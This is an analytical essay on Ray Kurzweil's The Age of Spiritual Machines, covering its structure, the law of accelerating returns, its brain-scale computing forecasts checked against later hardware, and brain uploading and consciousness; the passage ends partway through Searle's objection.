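# Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines: its argument, its structure and the Molly dialogues

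## How the book was written, how it is built and how it was first reviewed

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, subtitled *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*, is a work of popular science and forecasting by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Viking published it in January 1999. Kurzweil argues that computing power has grown exponentially for a century and will continue to. He predicts that a $1,000 computer will match the raw power of a human brain by about 2020, and that machines will reach human intelligence within another decade and then pass it. He expects people to accept such machines as conscious, and he predicts that by 2099 no clear line will separate humans from computers. Between the chapters he argues with an imaginary reader, later named Molly, who lives on into the future he describes.

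### Kurzweil before the book

By the age of 50, Kurzweil had built and sold four companies, according to Lyons's interview for Forbes, *Immortality at last* (1998). He had studied computer science and creative writing as an undergraduate at MIT, as Zacks noted in an interview for Technology Review, *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000).

Kurzweil founded the first company, Kurzweil Computer Products, in 1974. Its program could recognise printed letters in any typeface, while others of the time could handle only one or two. Kurzweil (1999) writes that the program was a solution in search of a problem until he sat next to a blind man on a plane, who said his only real handicap was being unable to read ordinary print. To build a machine that read books aloud, the company also had to invent a flat-bed scanner and a speech synthesizer. It announced the reading machine in January 1976, and the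 singer Stevie Wonder took home the first production unit. Xerox bought the company in 1980.

Wonder also prompted the synthesizer business. Kurzweil recalls Wonder complaining in 1982 that acoustic instruments had the rich sounds but most musicians could play only one or two of them. Kurzweil founded Kurzweil Music Systems to reproduce those sounds electronically, and he sold it in 1990, according to the Academy of Achievement. In 1982 he also started Kurzweil Applied Intelligence to make a word processor that takes dictation. The Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie bought that company for $53 million in 1997, after accounting fraud had badly weakened it, Tech Monitor reported.

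The speech company is the most relevant to the book. Dictation software needs a lot of speed and memory, so Kurzweil had to wait some fifteen years for personal computers that could run the product he wanted. That work may well have taught him to plan around the projected growth of computing power. He told Zacks that over twenty years he had developed a mathematical model of what would become feasible in computing power, memory and miniaturisation, and that he based his forecasts on it.

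Kurzweil had already published a set of predictions in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). The book grew out of a film he wrote in 1987 for a travelling museum exhibit, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Age of Intelligent Machines short film and book*. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion around 1998 (IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997) and that a worldwide network would link tens of millions of people.

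In chapter 8 of the 1999 book, Kurzweil reviews thirteen of these forecasts, which reviewers emphasized. They are not a fair sample, since he introduces them as "those predictions of mine that worked out particularly well". Even so, he admits that continuous speech recognition came several years late, and some of the others had not yet come true. Self-driving cars were still being tested, and Lernout & Hauspie was still putting together a demonstration of the translating telephone. Several of the thirteen concern speech, translation or synthesizers, where his own companies were building the products. That experience is a good reason to trust his forecasts of what such products would do in ten years, but a weaker reason to trust his forecasts about the brain.

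### The writing

Kurzweil dictated much of the book using his own company's software, Voice Xpress Plus, which came out while he was in the middle of writing. In *Q&A with Kurzweil's Ray Kurzweil* (February 1998), he said that personal computers had been able to handle continuous speech for only about six months. He reports dictating at around a hundred words a minute, though he changed his mind too often to write the book at that rate. He switched off the grammar checker in Microsoft Word because it flagged most of his sentences.

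In the acknowledgments, Kurzweil names two editors at Viking, Barbara Grossman and Dawn Drzal, and two researchers, Wendy Dennis and Nancy Mulford. He also lists 51 people who read the text, twelve of whom share his surname. The others include his editors, agent and researchers, and Jo Lernout, of the firm that had just bought his company. He thanks them all for their compliments and criticisms, and says the criticisms helped more.

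Kurzweil told Lyons that some early readers came away depressed, thinking that human beings were ending. He answered that people would continue by merging with their machines. In the prologue, he likewise says that humans will lose their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet, then retracts the statement because its truth depends on how one defines "human". In the autumn of 1998, before the book went on sale, it was discussed publicly at Lake Tahoe during Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder, one of the 51 readers. The moderator of that discussion later wrote Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021).

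Kurzweil described writing about the future as a kind of inventing, and he meant this fairly literally. He told Zacks that when people objected that no scanner could see the brain in enough detail to copy it, he came up with scanners the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries and scan the brain from inside. Much of the book's forecasting works this way. Imagining a device can show that a goal is not obviously impossible, but not that anyone will reach it on schedule.

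### How the book is built

The book has twelve chapters in three parts, after a prologue that contains nearly the whole thesis.

Part One, "Probing the Past", begins with the big bang and the question of why evolution speeds up. Kurzweil then asks whether an intelligence can create another one greater than itself, and what it would take to convince us that a computer has feelings. The last two chapters of this part are about method. Part Two, "Preparing the Present", covers the hardware for new brains, the bodies they will need, and the state of computers in 1999. The chapter on 1999 includes verse by a poetry program Kurzweil designed, paintings by Harold Cohen's robot Aaron, and a short story by a program named BRUTUS.1 about betrayal. The chapters of Part Three, "To Face the Future", are set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Kurzweil summarises each in the present tense, as if reporting.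 An epilogue on the fate of the universe follows, with a timeline and an appendix called "How to Build an Intelligent Machine in Three Easy Paradigms".

The paradigms are:

- recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller pieces of a problem, as a chess program does when it looks ahead move by move;
- neural nets, which are programs or chips made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, that learn from examples;
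- evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select among competing solutions.

Despite its jokey title, the appendix is important to the argument. In chapter 4 Kurzweil claims that simple methods combined with a lot of computation can solve a surprisingly wide range of problems that call for intelligence. If he is right, machines have mostly lacked computing power, and forecasting computing power gets you much of the way to forecasting machine intelligence.

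In a note at the front, Kurzweil invites impatient readers to jump from the prologue to Part Three and come back to the earlier chapters later. Kirkus Reviews counted this among the book's attractions. The drawback is that readers who skip ahead learn what 2029 is like before reading any of the reasons for expecting it.

### The thesis as seven premises

Kurzweil never numbers the steps of his case, but they come apart fairly cleanly.

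1. Technology continues biological evolution, and the whole process accelerates. The first cells took billions of years to form, Kurzweil told Zacks, while *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands, and technology has since taken over the lead because it moves faster than DNA can. He calls this the law of accelerating returns: in an evolutionary process, technology included, important advances come at ever shorter intervals.

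2. Computing will outlive Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expects that law to run out by 2020, when the features of a transistor will be a few atoms thick, and expects some other technology to carry the growth on.

3. Cheap hardware will match the brain by about 2020. Kurzweil puts the computers of 1999 at about a million times simpler than a brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred, and has their speed doubling every year. Twenty doublings make a million.

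4. The software will come from the brain itself and from reading. Reverse engineering the brain means scanning it to find out how its circuits process information, then building machines that work the same way. Kurzweil also expects computers to understand written documents by the 2010s, after which people can set them to read all the world's literature.

5. Machines that reach the human level will at once pass it, because they already have advantages that brains lack. Their circuits are at least a million times faster than neurons and their memories are exact. They can also hand over what they have learned, whereas a person who has spent years on French cannot copy it into a friend.

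6. Machines will claim to be conscious, and people will believe them.

7. Humans will merge with machines, through implants in the brain and through uploading, which means copying one particular person's brain into a computer (the book calls this downloading). By 2099 humans who exist as software far outnumber those who still think with neurons.

The first three premises are about quantities, while the fourth moves from a forecast about hardware to a forecast about minds. Kurzweil was aware of this. Malone (1999), in *Discussion between Ray Kurzweil and Kip Crosby, moderated by Mike Malone*, tried to sum up his position as machines with a thousand times the brain's power by 2020. Kurzweil corrected him, calling computing power necessary but not sufficient. He said a personal computer would equal one brain by 2020, but only in hardware, and that organising that power to have the flexibility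 of human intelligence would take until 2029.

The sixth premise predicts only what people will believe about machines, so it could come true even if the machines feel nothing or fall well short of a brain. In chapter 7, Kurzweil bases it on the human habit of seeing things as persons and on how persuasive the machines will be. He leaves open whether the machines will be right about themselves.

A claim that nobody will stop the process underlies all seven, and Kurzweil gave different reasons for it at different times. He told Zacks that any machine slightly more intelligent than its rivals takes over the market, so stopping the process would mean repealing economic competition. He told Lyons that the development was "part of the fundamental laws of the universe". The first reason is better, but it shows only that the process would be very hard to stop, since people do sometimes restrain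 competition when they are frightened enough.

### The first reviews

Most of the early general reviews were friendly, often citing Kurzweil's record. Chet Raymo, a physicist at Stonehill College, reviewed the book in the Boston Globe on 27 December 1998 and called his credentials as a computer guru "impeccable". *Spiritual computers* (1998), a mailing-list post from two days later, quotes the passage, which lists Kurzweil's inventions. Raymo also thought Kurzweil better than most at foreseeing the digital future, and welcomed the book as a challenge to beliefs people hold dear. He still thought well of Kurzweil's foresight in Science Musings' *The end is near?* (2005), where he judged the forecast of a brain-scale $1,000 computer by 2019 to be well on schedule. Lyle Feisel, a former professor of electrical engineering, wrote in *ASEE Prism* in December 1999 that Kurzweil's 1990 predictions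 had largely come true, and recommended the new book to engineers.

Jim Bencivenga went furthest in accepting the predictions. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, part review and part interview, he asked how seriously to take them and answered "Very", citing four of the 1990 forecasts. He also praised Kurzweil's precise ability to think exponentially. But he mistakenly gave the power of the human brain as about 20 billion calculations per second, a million times lower than the 20 million billion Kurzweil gave in the discussion with Malone. Kurzweil thought computers still had to improve by that same factor. In a companion piece, *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, David Nartonis called Kurzweil a "modern Edison" and found him persuasive, though he pointed out that toolmakers had also given the world weapons of mass destruction.

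Talbott (1999), in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, noticed how many reviewers relied on Kurzweil's earlier book, and thought they would not have taken such predictions seriously two or three decades before. He complained that Kurzweil does not distinguish technical predictions, such as the speed of future hardware, from claims about life and consciousness. This criticism seems to apply to the reviewers too. The 1990 forecasts they cited were about chess, networks, music and weapons, and their accuracy could not settle whether a machine has a mind.

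Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, wrote the most hostile of the general reviews, in *Science*, on 30 April 1999. She charged Kurzweil with getting his history wrong and his philosophy confused, and, as Talbott quotes her, the blunders inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". Some of the book's claims are loose enough to annoy a philosopher. In the note at the front, Kurzweil states as fact that a photon's path stays undecided until a conscious observer looks. In chapter 1 he relies on a similar idea but grants, in a parenthesis, that it belongs to "one perspective of quantum mechanics". Such errors damage his authority more than his argument, since none of the first three premises depends on them. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn challenged the argument more directly by denying that computation alone could produce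 a conscious mind.

The trade magazine Publishers Weekly was cooler about the writing in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Its review complained of "clunky prose" and a self-congratulatory tone, and found the book "very provocative, if not very persuasive". By contrast, the reviewer for Slashdot, a technology news site, thought the premise made sense but found Kurzweil much less clear about what kind of intelligence the machines would have, or whether people would be better off.

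Two reviewers disagreed about the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil uses to extend his argument past the end of Moore's law. The mathematician John Casti reviewed the book for *Nature* alongside *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which reaches much the same conclusions. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti (1999) wrote of the law that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely", and that anyone who accepted it had to regard the replacement of humans as imminent. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called it more a matter of faith than a law of nature, but acknowledged that the history of technology, as Kurzweil summarises it, seemed to support him.

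## The law of accelerating returns and the forecast of brain-scale computing by 2020

In chapter 1, Kurzweil derives the law of accelerating returns from a claim about time, starting with examples of things that slow down and things that speed up. The universe passed through three epochs in its first billionth of a second, but a comparable change now takes billions of years. A human embryo grows a body and a brain within a couple of months, but an adult may go decades between milestones. But in the history of life, technology and computing, the big events come closer together over time. Kurzweil wanted one explanation for both patterns because it might show whether computing would keep speeding up after Moore's law ended.

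### How Kurzweil derives the law

Kurzweil's explanation is disorder, or chaos, by which he means the random events that matter to a process, such as mutations in the evolution of life. According to his law of time and chaos, the interval between salient events grows or shrinks with the amount of chaos in the process. Salient events are those that change the nature of the process or strongly affect its future.

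Kurzweil derives two sublaws. Under the law of increasing chaos, which he applies to the universe and to a growing organism, the time between salient events lengthens as chaos grows exponentially. Under the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to evolution, that time shortens as order grows exponentially.

Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, and he measures it by how well the information fits. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves investment strategies it is making money. He doesn't equate order with predictability, since the sequence 01010101 is perfectly predictable and carries almost no information. Nor does he equate it with the amount of information, since a phone book twice as long holds more data but no more order.

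The rest of the derivation goes like this:

1. An evolutionary process is open to its surroundings and draws its variety from the disorder there. It can therefore gain order without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases in a closed system.
2. Evolution builds on its own order. DNA keeps a record of designs that work, and engineers use today's computers to design the next ones.
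3. Order therefore grows exponentially, salient events come faster, and the "returns" (the valuable products of the process) accelerate.
4. Technology continues evolution by other means, so it accelerates too.
5. Computation is "the essence of order" in technology, because it lets a machine vary its response to suit its surroundings. Computing power therefore grows exponentially, whatever happens to Moore's law.

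### Problems with the derivation

The most convincing part of Kurzweil's argument is the claim that evolution builds on its own results, since better tools help people make better tools. But this kind of feedback can produce many kinds of growth, and his argument requires the growth to be exponential.

Kurzweil can't derive exponential growth from order, because order has no unit. You can't call a quantity's growth exponential unless you can tell when the quantity has doubled, and he gives no way to tell whether a mammal has twice the order of a reptile. His 2001 restatement, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, is more careful. In it he writes only that order increases, and reserves the word "exponentially" for the rate of progress and for returns such as speed and cost-effectiveness. But he is still observing exponential growth rather than deriving it.

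The examples also fit the law too easily. Kurzweil says that chaos increases as a fertilised egg becomes a body of trillions of cells, and that this is why development slows down. Yet by his own definition a grown animal, which can feed and defend itself, surely has more order than an egg, so its milestones should be speeding up. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs vastly increased chaos, but he counts this as a gain in order because mammals took over afterwards. The law doesn't rule out much if a catastrophe and its absence both confirm it.

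The choice of salient events is also open to question. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis describes how he collected the milestones behind a central chart in Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He pooled 302 milestones from various timelines and grouped them into 28. One timeline came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis also suspects that recent events may only seem crowded together because people remember them better than remote ones, and he mentions an acquaintance who told him that Facebook belonged on the list.

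An exponential curve through those milestones put the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022. A willing reader could assign smartphones and deep learning to the first few dates, which tends to support Modis's suspicion, but nobody could find milestones for the later ones.

Even if all five steps held, they would give no dates, because the law contains no doubling time. Kurzweil has to estimate that from the history of computers. The law does give a reason to expect the trend to survive a change of technology. In a symposium with Kurzweil, printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein found this idea, if it could be formalized, more startling than anything in the book about spiritual machines. Kurzweil hasn't formalized it, so his forecast for computing rests mostly on the historical record.

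### The 49 machines

Kurzweil's chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, from the Analytical Engine, which he dates to 1900, to a Pentium II of 1998. Five are mechanical, three use relays, eleven use vacuum tubes, twelve use separate transistors and eighteen use integrated circuits. The scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil fitted a curve that was free to bend, and the result was nearly straight, rising slightly faster towards the end. He gives the doubling time as three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the late 1990s.

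This is good evidence that the growth is older than the microchip and survived four changes of hardware. It is weaker evidence for the yearly doubling, on which all his later forecasts depend. Only three of the machines date from the 1990s, all of them Pentium PCs, and there are none between 1987 and 1993. (The first machine on the list is also an odd choice, since Charles Babbage never finished building the Analytical Engine.)

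The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some device of 1901 could beat those of 2001. None could, but Lanier could accept that the rise was enormous and still doubt its exact shape, and the forecast for 2020 depends on that shape.

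### Whether the growth must level off

Kurzweil knew that exponential growth usually stops. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food or meet a predator, and anyone learning a skill improves quickly and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. He argued that when one method runs out, humans invent another, which "eliminates the leveling-off part of the S curve". He expected flat chips to give way to chips with thousands of layers, and then perhaps to computers that use nanotubes, light or DNA. He thought both resources that evolution needs, its own order and the chaos around it, were unbounded.

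Modis denies that anything in nature grows this way. He uses the logistic curve, or S-curve, X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on, it looks just like an exponential. The gap between the two reaches 15% only when growth has reached about 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for only about a sevenfold increase. Modis argues that a series of S-curves also levels off, because the series as a whole follows a larger S-curve.

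In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil called most of Modis's examples irrelevant. They included car accidents, AIDS deaths and American GDP, none of which is an information technology. Kurzweil wrote that the number of transistors on a chip belongs to one paradigm, but that the basic measure, calculations per second per dollar, had not slowed. He added that physics allowed a further improvement by a factor of trillions.

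Modis is surely right that the growth must end, but his forecasts show how hard it is to predict the limit while growth continues. He expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of eight from their level around 2012, when Intel's largest processor had about 3 billion. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion. He also predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

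Kurzweil's reply also has a drawback. In 1999 he applied the law to every evolutionary process and held that it drew on unbounded resources. By 2012 he was restricting it to information technology and accepting physical limits. The narrower law is easier to defend, but the big bang is no longer much evidence for it.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They pointed out that such laws are not physical laws, only claims that past rates of progress will predict future ones. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they also described a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find there is to know. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware,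 and that understanding the brain well enough to write that software would take a massive acceleration of science.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is predictable although each molecule's path is not. The comparison explains how thousands of unpredictable inventions could add up to a smooth curve, but physicists have tested the gas laws on countless samples, while Kurzweil has only the history of one planet. The complexity brake applies mainly to his plan to get software by scanning brains, and it gives no reason to expect chips to stop getting cheaper.

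### The sum for the brain

In chapter 6 Kurzweil uses the trend to forecast brain-scale computing by 2020. He estimates the brain's capacity at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He calls this estimate conservatively high and notes that others are ten to a thousand times lower.

Kurzweil bases his hardware forecast on special chips for running neural nets. In 1997, $2,000 worth of them could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. Doubling that every year for 23 years gives 2×10⁹ × 2²³, or about 1.7×10¹⁶, in 2020, which is close to his estimate for the brain. A few paragraphs later, however, he says a $1,000 computer will reach this speed. Starting from $1,000 worth of chips moves the date to 2021, which is within the "year or two" by which he admits he may be off.

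He gives other dates for other hardware:

- An ordinary $1,000 personal computer gets there in 2025. Working backwards at one doubling a year, that means a start of about 150 million calculations a second in 1998. Kurzweil prefers 2020 because he expects most computing by then to be of the neural-net kind.
- Memory for a brain, about 10¹⁵ bits, costs $1,000 in 2023. His own figures ($200 for a billion bits in 1998, with capacity doubling every eighteen months) actually give 2024.
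- Supercomputers reach the brain's speed around 2010.

At the symposium, Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than this. Kurzweil answered that it would hardly matter, since an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by 17, and a factor of a billion by 26. These delays are so short because he assumes that computing power doubles slightly more than once a year. If it doubles every two and a half years, a thousandfold error delays the forecast by 25 years.

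### What $1,000 bought

The supercomputer forecast was only two years early. IBM's Sequoia, completed in 2012, had a peak speed of about 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second at 64-bit precision. But governments can buy a bigger machine when chips improve more slowly than expected, so this is a weak test of price-performance.

For $1,000 machines, the result depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number. Comparing at low precision is arguably fairer, since neural nets tolerate it well. The table uses list prices and specifications for two Nvidia graphics cards widely used to run neural nets.

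| Card and launch | List price | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 2×10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, 2020 | $699 | 32-bit | 4.3×10¹³ | 470 times |
| RTX 3080, 2020 | $699 | 8-bit | 3.4×10¹⁴ | 60 times |
| RTX 5080, 2025 | $999 | 32-bit | 5.6×10¹³ | 360 times |
| RTX 5080, 2025 | $999 | 8-bit | 4.5×10¹⁴ | 44 times |

At 4-bit precision, the newer card still falls short by a factor of about 22. Allowing for inflation since 1999 would narrow the gaps by a factor of up to two. But chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while Kurzweil probably counted the pair as one, and adjusting for that would double the gaps. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) reported a larger miss because it used a worse machine. It found that an Apple iMac Pro running at 11 trillion calculations a second was about a thousand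 times too slow.

The forecast for 2020 missed by a factor of between 60 and 500, and the 2025 forecast for ordinary computers failed too. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but more slowly than Kurzweil assumed. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021. Kurzweil had based his yearly doubling on the assumption that every two years chips would hold twice as many processors and each would run twice as fast. Around 2005 clock speeds largely stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot, so further gains came mostly from adding processors.

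The computing power needed to match the brain is less certain. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. If the lowest estimate is right, a $1,000 computer had already passed the brain's computing power by 2020, but if the highest is right, $1,000 computers are still far from matching it.

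In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his likely maximum for the brain to about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A lower estimate is reasonable, since most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second. By his figures, a 2023 Google chip performed 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.3×10¹⁴ for $1,000, just above the new estimate. But on the 1999 schedule, $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁴ by about 2013, so the hardware was still about ten years late.

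### Whether cheap hardware was the right measure

Computing power was probably a useful measure of the direction of progress, but it was a poor way to predict dates. By Kurzweil's own estimate, the idle computers on the internet in 1999 already had more computing power than a brain, yet nobody could do anything very intelligent with them. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier argued that although computers were getting bigger and faster, it didn't follow that computer science was improving exponentially.

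In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips took nearly four times as long to double in price-performance.

Ho and colleagues also found that growth in the computing power used for training had contributed even more to the gains than better methods had. But much of that growth came from companies buying more chips, so it depended on their budgets as well as on the price of each chip.

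Kurzweil also considered progress in software. In his reply to Modis, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But he took his dates from his chart of 49 machines, which leaves out improvements in algorithms.

Volunteers working with the researcher Stuart Armstrong found that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as a whole were about evenly divided between right and wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments on 105 predictions for 2019 and rated more than half strongly wrong. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Some of the difference may come from how each side split the text into separate predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*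 argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to prove false.

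## Copying the brain, and whether the copy would be conscious

Kurzweil expected much of the software for the cheap hardware he predicted to come from the brain, and in chapter 6 he proposes two scanning projects, reverse engineering and uploading. Reverse engineering requires a lot of understanding of how the brain works but only a partial scan. Kurzweil thinks the wiring within a region is so repetitive that a small sample is enough, and that engineers can leave out whatever a machine doesn't need. He points to a Synaptics chip that copies the early stages of mammalian vision. Uploading requires less understanding but a complete scan of one person's brain, including memories. A technician could copy a brain "connection by connection, synapse by synapse" without knowing how its regions work together, though someone would still have to know which details matter, since much of a neuron only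 keeps the cell alive.

### How far the scanning has come

Kurzweil's method starts with a frozen dead brain. A scanner records every neuron and connection in a layer as thin as a synapse, a machine scrapes the layer away, and a computer assembles the records into a three-dimensional model. Because dead tissue decays, he would rather scan volunteers just before they die. He also expected magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to pick out single nerve fibres, ten microns across, in living people before 2010.

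Kurzweil compares the task with the Human Genome Project to show that a slow start doesn't matter. At 1991 speeds, reading the genome would have taken thousands of years, but the project's planners allowed fourteen years because they expected faster machines. The project finished in 2003, ahead of schedule. In a debate at MIT, transcribed in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he added that only 1% of the work was done halfway through the project.

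The comparison is fair for speed. But a genome is a string of about 3 billion letters that a machine can all read in the same way, while a brain has some 100 trillion tangled connections of varying strength. Reading the data is also only the first step. Kurzweil acknowledged in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that biologists had most of the genome's raw data but still needed to understand it.

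Slicing dead tissue has worked much as Kurzweil described, on a small scale. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 190,000 times as many synapses as that piece of mouse cortex. Scanning living people has made less progress. In 2024 the French Iseult scanner, the most powerful MRI machine for humans, produced brain images showing details of 0.2 millimetres, which is twenty times the width of a ten-micron fibre. At MIT in 2006, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would model all of the human brain's several hundred regions within twenty years, and they are still far from doing so.

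Machines learned to use language without brain scans, mainly by reading, which was the other source of software that Kurzweil had named in the prologue. Developers trained neural nets to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the models picked up their command of language from this training, whereas Kurzweil had expected machines to understand documents before they read widely. He was right that the software would come but largely wrong about its source, since brain research supplied only some early ideas for neural nets.

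### Jack and the pattern view

Uploading also raises the question of who would wake up in the computer. In chapter 3 Kurzweil explores it through Jack, a twenty-first-century man with poor hearing. Jack gets a cochlear implant, as some deaf people already had in 1999, and then switches on circuits that take over speech decoding from an ageing part of his brain. He adds implants for vision and then for memory. The memory implants also sharpen some memories he would rather have left dim. His friends notice the improvements, but he has the same humour and silly grin. If he goes on until no neurons are left, it is hard to say at which step he stopped being Jack.

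Now suppose he does it all at once. A scanner reads his brain without harming it, and a computer runs the result. The new Jack remembers walking into the scanner and says he is Jack, but the old Jack is still there. The old Jack may not know whether a copy exists, and technicians could make several. Destroying the old Jack looks like murder or suicide. A scan that destroys the brain as it reads does the copying and the killing together, so it ought to count as death too.

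Kurzweil defends the new Jack's claim to be Jack with the pattern view of identity, which holds that a person is a lasting pattern of matter and energy, whatever particles make it up. The atoms in our brains are constantly being replaced, and we survive. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which can last for years although the water is new every moment. On this view, the new Jack is Jack because he has the old Jack's pattern. Kurzweil then objects that the old Jack, waiting for someone to extinguish him, may suddenly see that the argument is flawed. He never answers this objection, and in chapter 6 he says only that there are strong arguments on both sides.

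The replacement of atoms shows that a person can survive without the original particles, but not that a matching pattern somewhere else is enough. The ripple in the stream lasts because new water keeps flowing through the same place, and an identical ripple in another river would be a second ripple. So the comparison better supports the claim that Jack survives getting implants one at a time than the claim that he survives as a scanned copy. Two living Jacks can't both be the one original person, since one could be in pain while the other felt fine.

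In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the continuation of one's memories and character matters much more in survival than strict identity does, and that they could continue in two people at once. His view would preserve most of what Kurzweil wants, although the old Jack would have to accept that his own death is less bad than it seems. Kurzweil doesn't consider this in chapter 3, yet by the end of chapter 6 he promises a kind of immortality to anyone who makes frequent backups. That promise offers little to the person being scanned unless something like the pattern view is true.

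### Kurzweil's view of consciousness

Jack's friends could also be wrong about something more basic, because the new Jack might feel nothing at all. Kurzweil reviews several schools of thought on consciousness and finds none of them satisfactory:

- Consciousness is a machine reflecting on itself. On this view a program that models and examines its own workings is conscious, and nothing more needs explaining. Kurzweil grants that the view is consistent, but it leaves out his own experience of red, which no account of wavelengths and neurons conveys.
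- The logical positivists held that only sense experience, and what follows from it logically, is worth discussing. Kurzweil traces this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work and objects that Wittgenstein later returned to the questions he had told everyone to pass over.
- Consciousness is a different kind of stuff, as basic as particles and forces. If it interferes with matter, Kurzweil expects experiments to refute the theory, and if it doesn't, nobody can check.
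- We are too stupid to understand it, as a giraffe is too stupid to understand its own brain. Kurzweil replies that anyone able to ask the question can understand the answer, which any parent of a four-year-old could dispute.
- "Thinking is as thinking does." This is his name for the position of the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge converse by text with a machine and a human. If the judge can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes what is now called the Turing test.

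Kurzweil thinks all these schools are right together but insufficient separately. He connects this view with his Unitarian upbringing, in which he studied the world's religions as many paths to the truth, and he admits that on its face it "is contradictory and makes little sense". It does seem contradictory, because if one school is right that there is nothing further to explain, another can't also be right that consciousness is a basic ingredient of the universe. He appeals to quantum mechanics, where physicists learned to treat light as both wave and particle. But physicists can use a single mathematical theory to predict what light will do in each experiment, and Kurzweil has no comparable theory of the mind.

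His forecast doesn't depend on the synthesis. He predicts that before 2030 machines will sincerely declare "I think, therefore I am", and that people will believe them. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), he called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". At MIT he gave his own view, that consciousness emerges from complex systems, whatever their material. He added that this wasn't a scientific claim, because nobody could build a consciousness detector without putting some philosophical assumption into it.

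Kurzweil uses "spiritual" in the title to mean conscious. At the end of chapter 7 he discusses research on a small region of the frontal lobe that becomes active during religious experience, and a biofeedback system, made by a company of which he was a director, that turns a listener's brain waves into calming music. He expects people to be able to call up and strengthen spiritual experiences once they know the brain processes behind them. But "Just being—experiencing, being conscious—is spiritual," he writes, so a machine that claims to be conscious is already claiming to be spiritual. He expects machines to pray, meditate and attend houses of worship, real and virtual, but they need not do any of this to be spiritual in his sense.

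### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999 under the title "I Married a Computer". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers may come to do everything Kurzweil predicts. Searle grants this for the sake of argument, so better machines can't refute him.
2. A computer works by shuffling symbols that mean nothing to it. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second and scored them, but had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces.
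3. Shuffling symbols by rule isn't enough for understanding. Suppose a man who knows no chess sits in a room, receives meaningless symbols, looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols out. With a good enough book he wins games, yet he understands nothing about chess.
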